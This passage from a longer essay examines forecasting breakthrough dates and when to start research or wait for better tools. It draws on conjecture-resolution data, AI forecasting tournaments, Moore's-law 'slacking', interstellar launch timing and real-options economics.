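Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a study by the research group AI Impacts. In 2014 the group gathered conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, where applicable, resolved. It updated the list in 2020. Leaving out open conjectures would have made the typical wait look too short, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts an open conjecture as having lasted at least until the present. The share still unresolved falls exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, so about 0.6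 per cent of open conjectures are resolved each year.

A constant hazard rate produces an exponential curve, so the study seems to support that assumption. The close fit is surprising, though, because conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the easy ones should be solved first. If their hazard rates varied as much as in the prior with shape 1, a third of them would still be open after 234 years, whereas an exponential curve leaves only a quarter. Perhaps well-known conjectures are all about equally hard. It seems more likely that the number of mathematicians and the quality of their methods grew over the centuries, roughly offsetting the increasing difficulty of the remaining conjectures.

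Bergal points out that the sample may also be misleading. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the typical wait look too short. Some conjectures may have become famous because they were especially hard, which would make the wait look too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The study also has few data points for the longest waits.

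Even so, the figure is a useful check on optimism. If the researcher in the running example had used 117 years as her starting guess instead of 10, her hazard rate would now be 0.8 per cent a year and her median wait would be 127 years. The choice of comparison class affects her forecast far more than the decade of failed work. To justify the shorter guess, she would need a reason to think her problem is easier than a famous conjecture. She may well have one, since most research problems are easier.

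Such a rate can also change quickly. Scientific American reports that large language models began to help with the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of this help was an advanced form of literature search, but in at least two cases a model produced an original and valid proof with little human input. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI systems had solved hundreds more open problems by October 2026.

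Anyone who used the 117-year half-life in 2020 to forecast the following decade was relying on a rate from before these systems existed. Popper's argument would lead us to expect this problem. The change was partly foreseeable, however. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes an older prediction by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that computers would become good enough at proving theorems "during the next century" to revolutionise pure mathematics. He was apparently right about what would happen, but his hundred-year range gave little indication of when.

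### Forecasts that were too slow

Gowers's prediction is hard to score because it included no probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts with probabilities since 2022, when it ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and the others were "superforecasters", who have the best records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

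The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and the experts 8.6 per cent. The experts had given probabilities of 21 to 44 per cent to the scores that AI later achieved on three standard tests of language models, and the superforecasters had given 7 to 20 per cent.

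These four failures have much the same cause. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a forecaster who missed that was bound to do badly on all four questions. A forecaster can also give a probability of 8.6 per cent to something that then happens and not have made a mistake. Telling bad luck from bad judgment takes many unrelated questions, and the tournament has few on AI.

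The institute later found a similar result. In late 2025, the median expert on its panel expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and according to a comment published with the post, other leading models had already solved three between them.

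Forecasts about unsolved mathematics come closer to predicting when an idea will arrive. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but formal validation could take several years.

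Even if the proof holds up, a median forecast of 2054 does not show that the researchers ruled out 2026. That depends on the probability they gave to the early years. Todd says his own was 7 per cent by the end of 2027. A panel surveyed in 2025 did better, at least on an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

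### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, sixty times the actual figure of 0.01 million.

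Governments have done no better with target dates. Willis lists three from the United States:

- The campaign against cancer that began in 1971 assumed a cure in less than ten years.
- A fusion programme aimed at a working commercial plant by the mid-1990s.
- A national plan promised effective prevention and treatment of Alzheimer's disease by 2025.

People set such targets partly to win support, so the targets may not be sincere forecasts. Researchers should therefore discount them heavily.

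Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a very rapid rise to superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

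A forecast can also be right about a test and wrong about what people care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete, judged by how long the task would take a person. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that METR published a result of 3.1 hours in May, so the experts again seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

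But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such results with the work that AI does inside the companies that build it. At 80 per cent success, he finds a task length of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from test scores give lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field can often finish a task up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from how messy real work is. Somebody waiting for a tool has to forecast when it will be good enough for her purposes, which may be long after it passes a test.

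### Dates that move

A forecast also changes while people wait. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is about a system that passes a specified set of tests. At the end of August 2025, the median answer was 19 April 2027. By June 2026, under ten months later, the predicted date had become fourteen months later, 23 June 2028. By late October 2026, it had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027. Over the same four months, the median for a more demanding "general" AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030.

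Forecasters can move a date later without having made an error. With a known and constant hazard rate, the median date moves one year later for every year in which nothing happens. In the running example it moves two years later, because the researcher is also learning that the rate is probably low. The fourteen-month shift on Metaculus lies between these two cases, so the passage of time alone could explain it. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026. It didn't, so they had to move that probability to later dates.

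A jump in the other direction is harder to explain without news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that individual forecasters revised their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the even-odds date was 2116. The two questions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to justify a 69-year gap. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

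### What a usable forecast looks like

Combining people's forecasts helps, since the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Extending the current trend also helps, and the individual forecasters could not beat that rule or even the rule that nothing will change. But predicting no change is little use to anyone waiting for an enabling idea, because that forecast will be right every year until the idea arrives.

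Skilled forecasters are worth asking about the near future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. That lead is impressive, but it is still only a matter of months. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people and cost much less to use. Researchers still have to find out how far the systems' skill extends beyond the usual kinds of question, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Nobody has a long enough record to deserve much deference about an idea that may be decades away.

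The forecast should give probabilities for different dates, including a probability that the idea never comes. For example, the median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Because these dated estimates assume agreement before 2100, they must be multiplied by 80 per cent to get the overall chances. The overall chance is then about 40 per cent by 2050 and reaches 50 per cent only some years later, though multiplying medians is a little rough.

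The researcher in the running example can write her forecast in the same form. She gives the idea about a 5 per cent chance of arriving this year, 20 per cent within five years, 33 per cent within ten and 50 per cent within twenty, and a 17 per cent chance of taking more than a century. If she has any doubt that the idea exists, she should lower the first four figures. She should also record the assumptions behind her forecast, such as her starting guess of ten years, so that she can revise the figures when she learns more.

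Above all, she should not shorten this to "in about twenty years" and plan for that date. By her own figures, the idea has only a 13 per cent chance of arriving within five years of that date.

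## Calculating the best start when tools improve steadily

The forecasts so far concern a single missing idea, whose date is very uncertain. Some researchers can already do the work but are waiting for better tools, which arrive more predictably. Their tools improve every year, so the same job would take less time if they began it later. If the tools improve at a steady rate, a short calculation gives the best time to start.

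### Slacking and Moore's law

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), considered someone with a large calculation to run and enough money for one computer. They assumed Moore's law in the form that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Their derivation goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the job would take *N* months on a computer bought today. A computer bought after *s* months is 2^(*s*/18) times as fast, so the job would take *N*·2^(−*s*/18) months on it.
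2. Counting from today, the job finishes after *s* + *N*·2^(−*s*/18) months.
3. The first month or so of waiting shortens the run at a rate of *N*·ln 2/18 months per month. This exceeds the time lost only if *N* is greater than 18/ln 2, which is about 26 months.
4. For a longer job, the buyer should wait until the gain from further waiting just equals the time lost. This happens after 26·ln(*N*/26) months, when the run itself has shrunk to 26 months.

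A 20-month job therefore finishes soonest if it starts today. For a job of 41.2 months, the best wait is 12 months. The job then takes 26 months and ends in month 38, about three months sooner than if it had started today. For a job of 100 months, the best wait is about 35 months, and the job finishes in month 61 instead of month 100.

The exact starting date matters little for a long job. The owner of the 100-month job could start in month 24 or month 48 and still finish before month 64. She could even wait eight years, run the job in under three months on a much faster computer, and finish no later than if she had started today.

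In *Simulations*, Frenkel (2012) presents this sum as a race between a group that starts now and one that waits for a faster machine. He concludes that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He assumes that nobody upgrades the computer during the run, an assumption he calls somewhat unrealistic.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the owner of the 100-month job could move it to the newest machine every month at no cost, she would start today and finish in about 41 months, 20 months sooner than with the best wait in the original calculation. Progress makes waiting worthwhile there only because starting commits her to an old machine.

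### When to leave for another star

A starship's crew can hardly upgrade their ship on the way. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when to leave for Barnard's Star, about six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, a ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second would take 12,000 years to get there, and a faster ship would overtake it. But people who always expect a faster ship may never leave, which Kennedy called an incentive trap.

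The incentive to wait eventually ends, however. Kennedy found that with growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, for a trip of 145 years, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). The formula for computers gives almost the same answer if the 1.4 per cent is growth in available power. The energy a ship needs rises with the square of its speed, so speed would double about every 100 years. The threshold is then 100/ln 2, or 144 years, and the best wait is 144·ln(12,000/144), or about 637 years. A ship that leaves after that arrives later, though only slightly at first. For example, a ship leaving in 690 years would arrive 790 years from now, ten years after a ship that left at the best time.

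The answer is much more sensitive to the growth rate. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated the rate from historical records. An early steam locomotive moved at about one metre a second in 1804, and Voyager 1 was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second in 2015, so speed doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, the best time to depart on Kennedy's trip would be in about 137 years instead of 635, if we ignore relativity. Heller warns that such growth rates are "notoriously hard to determine or predict".

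Relativity matters because a ship travelling at more than half the speed of light can't double its speed. Heller therefore assumed that the energy people can give a probe keeps growing, even when its speed barely increases. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, he found no gain from waiting once a probe can travel at 19.6 per cent of the speed of light. The older formula gives 19.9 per cent, so the correction is small for the nearest stars. It is larger for stars ten light years away, where it lowers the best launch speed from 46 to 40 per cent.

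Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny sails to the stars, aims to reach 20 per cent of the speed of light in about 2040. If speeds followed Heller's historical trend, they would reach that level in 2191. A planner who relied on the trend would be wrong by about 150 years if Starshot succeeded.

Kennedy refused to count on such leaps. In his last paragraph, which Centauri Dreams quotes, he called it "wrong for interstellar voyagers to delay a departure" in the hope of a breakthrough that beats the known growth rate. He reasoned that overall growth is the sum of progress in many connected sectors, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the total suddenly. He also pointed out that if growth rates change, leaving earlier may be better.

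This argument is reasonable for a whole economy but weaker for a single field. Frenkel gives an example from his own field, molecular simulation. In the 1960s, a researcher could have used Moore's law to predict fairly accurately how large a system people would be able to simulate in 2012, but not which algorithms they would use to study rare events. In some cases, better algorithms saved more time than faster computers did.

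The researcher in the running example has a more basic difficulty, because she has no value for *N*. Her problem lacks an enabling idea, so she can't say how many months it would take with present tools. A breakthrough that comes at random needs a different calculation.

### When only part of the work speeds up

Even a researcher who knows *N* will rarely have a job that consists entirely of computing. Suppose that better tools speed up only a fraction *f* of the work, and that this part gets twice as fast every *d* months. The job then finishes after

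*s* + (1 − *f*)*N* + *fN*·2^(−*d*′), where *d*′ = *s*/*d*.

The middle term stays the same however long she waits. Waiting therefore helps only if *N* exceeds *d*/(*f*·ln 2), and the best wait is then (*d*/ln 2)·ln(*fN*·ln 2/*d*). When *f* is one half, the shortest job for which waiting helps is twice as long as when *f* is 1.

This table shows a 100-month job with a doubling time of 18 months.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Shortest job worth delaying | Best wait | Time saved |
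|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 months | 35 months | 39 months |
| 75% | 35 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| 50% | 52 months | 17 months | 7 months |
| 25% | 104 months | none | none |

When *f* falls from 100 to 50 per cent, the saving drops by more than four-fifths. A researcher who spends three-quarters of her time on work the new tools don't speed up should start a 100-month project now, even though the remaining quarter would get faster every year.

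The formula also counts a month of waiting as equal to a month of work, but a researcher with other good projects loses less by waiting. If she counts a month of waiting as half a month of work, the threshold for a job in which every part speeds up falls from 26 months to 13. She would finish later than she could have, but spend less of her own time on the job.

Delaying research sometimes does no harm. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Project Uranus, a study of how best to use the planet's natural resources once people can get there. In the example, the study would take five years with present tools but only one year with a tool that will arrive in ten years, and nobody will reach Uranus for thirty years. Starting now would waste four years of work, because nobody could use the results before then. The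 argument fails if people need the results before the tool arrives, as they may in AI safety research.

### Waiting for better AI tools

*The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, discusses Kennedy's idea in relation to AI timelines. A researcher planning a three-year project in 2026 might reasonably ask whether to wait for better AI tools. To use the formula, she needs a doubling time and a value for *f*.

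Any doubling time the researcher uses for the speed of research is an assumption. METR measures the length of task that AI can complete, which is different from the speed of research. When AI goes from completing four-hour tasks to completing eight-hour ones, it can take over more of her project, but the project does not necessarily take half as long. The number of AI workers is not a reliable measure either. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling all the inputs to research need not double the speed of progress. Two teams might do the same work, and a second copy of an idea is worth very little.

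Her *f* depends on her field. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers said that hypotheses and planning take up relatively little of a project's time. They all expected engineering tasks to be the main driver of automation over the next five years. This suggests a fairly high *f* for AI research. It would be much lower for someone who has to wait for plants to grow or patients to recover.

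Suppose that AI speeds up half of her 36-month project, and that this half gets twice as fast every 12 months. Waiting helps only if the project is longer than about 35 months, so she should wait for three weeks, which would save her less than a day. If the doubling time is six months, she should wait about six months and would finish three months sooner. If AI speeds up only a quarter of the project, she should start now if the doubling time is 12 months. With a six-month doubling time, she should wait about ten days, which would save her only a few hours.

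The value of *f* also falls as tools improve. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) reports that AI agents can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but a person may need days or weeks to check them. Suppose writing code used to take 18 of the project's 36 months, and AI has cut this to two. The project now takes 20 months, and further progress in coding can speed up only a tenth of it. The project is therefore more attractive than before, but there is little reason to wait for AI to write code even faster. This would change if AI also became good at checking the code.

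Above all, a researcher can usually switch to a better model halfway through a project. Like the computer owner who upgrades every month, she then has no reason to wait for better tools. Barnes, an astronomer, similarly wrote in November 2026 that a project that is intractable today may become tractable in a few months, so it may be worth starting a groundbreaking one now in the hope that more capable agents will finish it sooner. This is his judgment, and he has no data on how such projects turn out. He also warns against taking on much larger problems just because AI is available, since checking and publishing the results can take a lot of work.

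Starting now is riskier when it ties a group to one system, as when a laboratory rebuilds its whole workflow around an AI model that will soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) models this choice for a firm that can deploy AI fully now, wait and decide later, or run a small pilot to learn how to use AI before deciding. In Tewari's model, a firm that deploys fully now gains only part of any later improvement in the technology.

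In an example of the model with invented numbers, today's AI is worth 1 to the firm in each period, and next period's will be worth either 1 or 5, with equal chances. Full deployment costs 2.

- If the firm deploys now and its system captures a quarter of the improvement, it gets 1 today and expects 1.5 next period. After paying the cost of 2, it is 0.5 ahead.
- If the firm waits, it deploys only if the AI turns out to be worth 5. It then gains 3, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average.
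- If a pilot makes the firm half as good again at using AI, the good outcome is worth 7.5 instead of 5. The pilot is then worth 2.75 on average, minus what it costs.

The pilot beats waiting if it costs less than 1.25. More generally, Tewari shows that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. He also finds that faster expected progress can weaken the case for full deployment over waiting if the installed system captures little of the improvement. If the system is easy to upgrade, deploying now may be best.

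Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and his model is about companies adopting AI. It includes no data on research and leaves out competition. Still, the distinction between trying a tool and committing to it also applies well in a laboratory. A researcher can spend a month testing AI on one part of her project without redesigning the rest.

A researcher who waits may also no longer want to do the same project. *The unintended consequences of large language models* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who first spend time finding out how good a project is and then either develop it or drop it. If AI shortens the first stage, researchers drop more projects and develop the rest less thoroughly, because their time has become more valuable. A project that seemed worth doing in 2026 could then fall below the researcher's standard. If AI mainly shortens the routine work of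 publishing, her standard falls instead, and she would be more likely to finish the project.

### How waiting can go wrong

A trend may slow down after somebody has decided to rely on it. Frenkel notes that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Suppose the doubling time for computers lengthens from 18 months to 36 just as the wait begins. After a 35-month wait, the 100-month job now finishes in month 86 instead of month 61, which is still 14 months sooner than if it had started at once. After a 12-month wait, the 41.2-month job finishes in month 45, later than if it had started at once. If progress stops altogether, waiting delays that job by a year instead of saving three months. Waiting is therefore a poor bet for a job only slightly above the threshold.

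A researcher who waits also misses what she would have learned by doing the work. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalls running a computation for a year in 1982 on a machine that cost $100,000. His $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours, but he says he would have learned nothing at the time if he hadn't written and tested the code. Readers of One Useful Thing say that people get better at using AI tools with practice, and that someone who has learned the subject can judge the results. In the formula, practice would reduce *N* for the next project, which could easily outweigh a few months saved on this one.

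The trend may depend on people who don't wait. The same reader of Centauri Dreams points out that if everyone held off buying computers until next year's model, the sales that pay for faster computers would collapse. One researcher can ignore this because her purchase makes no difference, but a field that uses specialised instruments may be their only customer, so if nobody in it buys this year's instrument, there may be no better one next year.

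Rivals may also start without waiting, but this is less of a threat when the job is long and nobody can upgrade. A rival who starts the 100-month job today finishes 39 months after someone who waits for the best moment. In a reply on Centauri Dreams, Kennedy says the calculation matters to competing groups for this reason, since those who leave at the wrong time could arrive last. But a rival who moves the job to each new computer would finish in month 41 and win easily. A rival also wins by starting first on any job shorter than 26 months. Losing such a race can do more harm than the delay itself because, as Kennedy (2013) writes of space travel, only the first to arrive can be sure of a return on their investment.

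## Calculating the value of preparation when breakthroughs come at random

There is no best date to start on a problem when the idea that would make it feasible may come next month or never. The researcher in the running example can still calculate how much of her time to spend preparing for the idea while she waits. Economists who study investment have developed most of the method, beginning with the value of delaying a decision.

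### The option to wait

In their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck imagine a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will change to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

- If the firm builds now, it expects revenue worth $2,200 today, so it gains $600.
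- If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen, and then gains $1,700. This happens half the time and comes a year later, so waiting is worth $773 today.

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $173 more, because a firm that waits never builds a factory whose widgets sell for $100. A firm that builds now gives up the option to wait and should count that loss as a cost of building. Economists call this approach real-options theory, because it treats a chance to invest like a financial option.

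The example assumes that the firm can't get its money back, can still build next year, and will learn the new price just by waiting. A researcher can't get her years back either, but she may find it hard to return to the problem later, and she will learn some of what she wants to know only by working on it.

### When improvement comes in jumps

Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, applied the theory to a firm waiting for better technology. The firm can't undo its choice and doesn't know when the next improvement will come or how large it will be. Frequent or large improvements make it wait longer. They also concluded that a firm with a limited number of switches could ignore the option to wait and use an ordinary calculation of profit. In 2001, Ulrich Doraszelski found an error in this part of their work and showed that such a firm should wait longer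 than the ordinary calculation suggests.

The difference can be large. *R&D Investment and Technology Adoption* (Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes, 2010) gives an example with invented numbers. Efficiency starts at 1, and new technologies arrive at random, once a year on average, each adding 0.1. The firm's yearly profit is 200 times the square of its efficiency, and its discount rate is 10 per cent. It can switch technologies only once, at a cost of 1,600.

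After four jumps, switching is better than keeping the old technology forever, and a firm that switched then would be worth about 2,219. The best policy is to wait for the eighteenth jump, which takes 18 years on average and makes the firm worth 4,172.5. The firm waits so long because it can switch only once and each jump adds more profit than the last.

The researcher's problem is simpler because she is waiting for a single jump. Suppose the idea has a constant hazard rate *h*, and she values a result a fraction *r* less for each year it is delayed. Gaining one year's output when the idea arrives is then worth *h*/(*h* + *r*) years of output to her today. If *h* is 5 per cent and *r* is 3 per cent, this is five-eighths of a year's output.

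### When only the work can settle the question

The price of widgets changes whether or not the firm builds a factory. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, contrasts this with technical uncertainty, which is about how much time, effort and material a project will take. The firm can resolve technical uncertainty only by doing the work, so it learns nothing by waiting.

In one of his examples, a project worth $2.80 on completion needs a first stage costing $1. There is an even chance that this stage finishes the project. Otherwise, the firm needs a second stage costing $4. The expected cost of completing the project is $3, so it looks like a loss of 20 cents. But the firm can stop after the first stage if the second is needed. It then pays $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an average gain of 40 cents, so it should start.

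In his other example, the project is worth $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year the cost will be either $2 or $4 for reasons outside the firm's control. Starting now gains 20 cents, while waiting and starting only if the cost has fallen gains 60 cents on average.

Pindyck also derives how much technical uncertainty is worth. If *V* is the value of the finished project and there is no discounting, the firm should start whenever the expected cost is below

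(1 + *β*²/2)·*V*,

where *β* measures the technical uncertainty. When the standard deviation of the total cost is as large as the expected cost, *β* is 1. The project is then worth starting even if its expected cost is almost 50 per cent above its value, provided that the firm can abandon it along the way.

Outside uncertainty discourages starting, and its effect is usually stronger than that of technical uncertainty, which encourages it. Pindyck considers a project worth 10 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. With no uncertainty, the firm should start if the expected cost is below 8.9. Technical uncertainty with a *β* of 1 raises this limit to 13.8, but if outside costs also fluctuate by 20 per cent a year, the limit falls to 7.6.

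He applies this to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, when a kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and the average plant expected to spend $1,435 to build it. If technical uncertainty had been the only kind, the most a utility should have been willing to spend was between $1,609 and $1,881. But regulators kept changing the rules, and even a low estimate of the resulting fluctuations in cost lowered that limit to between $1,260 and $1,293. On these figures, the owner of an average plant should have waited to see what the regulators did.

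A researcher usually faces both kinds of uncertainty. She has reason to wait, because a breakthrough in a neighbouring field would cut her costs whether or not she was working on the problem, but also reason to start, because she can only find out whether her own approach works by trying it. Pindyck expects the second kind, technical uncertainty, to be far more important in research and development, where *β* "could easily exceed 1".

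This is plausible for a problem that few people have tried, but in the running example people have already spent ten years finding out how hard the problem is. The first stage in Pindyck's example has an even chance of completing the project, while the researcher's chance of finding the idea in a year is presumably below 5 per cent, since that figure covers everyone who might find it. Success would therefore have to be worth more than twenty years of output to justify a year's attempt, unless the attempt also taught her something else of value. She has a better case for running a small test that nobody has tried and whose result would change what she does next.

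### When deferral wins

Suppose that the idea will arrive on the same day whatever the researcher does, and that she can then enter the field at once, with no disadvantage from having been away. In that case, deferring the work is better, because starting now would take time without improving her position when the idea arrives. This holds for any hazard rate, so she doesn't need to forecast the date.

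It can fail in two ways. Her own work may make the idea come sooner, or she may be slow to return.

Suppose first that the researcher can raise the hazard rate from *h* to *h* + *k* by spending a share *c* of her time on the problem until the idea comes, and that the idea's arrival is worth *V* years of output to her.

1. If she does nothing, her prospect of the idea is worth *hV*/(*h* + *r*).
2. If the idea came today she would have *V* instead. The difference is *V*·*r*/(*h* + *r*), which is all she gains when her work produces an idea that would otherwise have come later from someone else.
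3. Each year her work has a chance *k* of bringing about this gain. It is worth doing if *k*·*V*·*r*/(*h* + *r*) is greater than *c*.

With a hazard rate of 5 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the fraction *r*/(*h* + *r*) is three-eighths. If the idea is worth ten years of output to her and she can raise the hazard rate from 5 to 6 per cent, she should spend at most 3.75 per cent of her time on it, or about two weeks a year. If nobody else would ever find the idea, the fraction is 1 and the limit is 10 per cent. So her attempts are worth most on problems that others are unlikely to solve.

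Hagspiel and colleagues also let their firm pay for its own research centre. The best centre raises the arrival rate from 1 to 2.356 technologies a year, but the firm still waits 17.4 years on average before switching, compared with 18 without the centre, because it uses the faster progress mainly to wait for a much better technology. After paying for the centre, the firm is worth 4,314.3 instead of 4,172.5, a gain of only about 3 per cent. The costs are invented, but the example shows that more than doubling the rate of progress need not add much profit when technologies would keep improving anyway.

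### The upkeep rule

A researcher who can't affect when a breakthrough comes may still gain by being ready for it. Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1990 that an organisation must be able to recognise, absorb and apply outside knowledge to benefit from it, an ability they called absorptive capacity. The same is true of a person. Someone who has kept up with a field will probably notice sooner that a new idea matters, and she will need less time to start using it.

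Let *B* be the gain from being ready when the idea arrives, compared with returning unprepared. In the running example, *B* is three years of ordinary output. This would be true if, for instance, she needed four years to get going without preparation and one year with it, and produced nothing in the meantime. *B* is only part of the value of solving the problem, since she may be able to get most of that value even if she returns unprepared.

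Upkeep is the share of her working time that she spends each year on staying ready. Tewari leaves this cost out of his model of AI adoption, where a firm that waits pays nothing, and he notes that including it would make doing nothing the best choice in some cases. The rule for when to pay it is short:

1. In a short period of length d*t*, upkeep costs *c*·d*t*.
2. The idea arrives in that period with probability *h*·d*t*, and if she is ready she gains *B*.
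3. Upkeep is therefore worth paying as long as *h*·*B* is greater than *c*.

The discount rate doesn't affect the rule, because the cost and the possible gain fall in the same period, but it does affect how much the whole policy is worth. If the hazard rate is constant, paying upkeep until the idea comes is worth (*hB* − *c*)/(*h* + *r*). A higher discount rate reduces this amount but can't turn a gain into a loss.

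With a hazard rate of 5 per cent and a *B* of three years, *h*·*B* is 0.15, so she can justify spending up to 15 per cent of her working time on upkeep this year. That is a little under four days a month if she works 25 days. If upkeep takes the full 15 per cent, she is no better off than if she did none.

The limit falls as she waits, because after *t* more years without the idea her hazard rate is down to 1/(20 + *t*). Upkeep is then worth paying until

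*t* = *B*/*c* − 20.

If staying ready takes 10 per cent of her time, she should stop after ten more years without success. If it takes 5 per cent, she can continue for 40 years, which is longer than most researchers have left in their careers. If it takes 20 per cent, she should not begin.

The benefit of this rule is smaller than it may appear. If upkeep takes 10 per cent of her output and she continues it for up to ten years, the idea has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, so her expected gain is one year of output. The expected loss to upkeep is 0.81 years, which leaves a net gain of about ten weeks, ignoring discounting. If upkeep takes 5 per cent, the net gain is about 11 months. She would usually do better to look for a less demanding way of staying ready than to work out the exact year to stop.

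The rule also assumes that she can become ready again quickly if she stops preparing and then changes her mind. If getting back to the same level takes a year, she should keep preparing somewhat longer than the formula suggests whenever good news might still come.

### When the hazard rate changes for other reasons

The estimated rate falls only because of what the researcher learns by waiting, but the true rate may also change. In *Optimal Value of a Firm Investing in Exogeneous Technology* (Pólvora, 2012), the rate depends on the time since the last innovation. The chance that the next one has come within *t* years is 1 minus e to the power −*H*, where *H* is the sum of the hazard rates over those years. In one case, the rate is zero just after an innovation, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. A researcher with such a forecast would do no upkeep at first, begin when *h*·*B* rose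 above *c*, and stop when *h*·*B* fell below *c* again.

When the rate of breakthroughs is rising, it can be right to leave a field alone for a long time. If the rate is 1 per cent a year now and doubles every decade, upkeep of 10 per cent becomes worthwhile only after about 17 years. There is a 29 per cent chance that the idea will come before then, while she is unprepared. She accepts that risk because the expected benefit of being ready during those years is smaller than the upkeep.

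People who wait may also learn at an uneven pace. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthrough* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) models a firm whose suppliers will develop a better technology once demand reaches a threshold the firm does not know. The firm becomes more pessimistic when demand reaches a new high without a breakthrough. It learns nothing while demand stays below that high, because suppliers who didn't act at a higher level of demand won't act at a lower one. Similarly, the researcher learns very little from a year in which people only repeat old attempts. If discovery depends on serious effort, she also shouldn't assume a 5 per cent chance of success in such a year.

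Uncertainty about when the arrival rate will change can favour investing sooner. *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes, 2015) models a firm that expects the rate to change if nothing new appears for some time. When the firm is less sure how long that time is, it invests sooner, whereas standard real-options theory predicts that it would wait longer.

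### Preparation paid for once

Some preparation needs no yearly payment. A researcher may learn a branch of mathematics, collect a set of data or build a piece of equipment, and then leave it until the idea comes. Early work of this kind may lose value at a rate of decay *δ*. Its value today follows from these steps:

1. The idea arrives around year *t* with probability *h*·e^(−*ht*)·d*t*.
2. By then the preparation is worth *B*·e^(−*δt*), because of decay.
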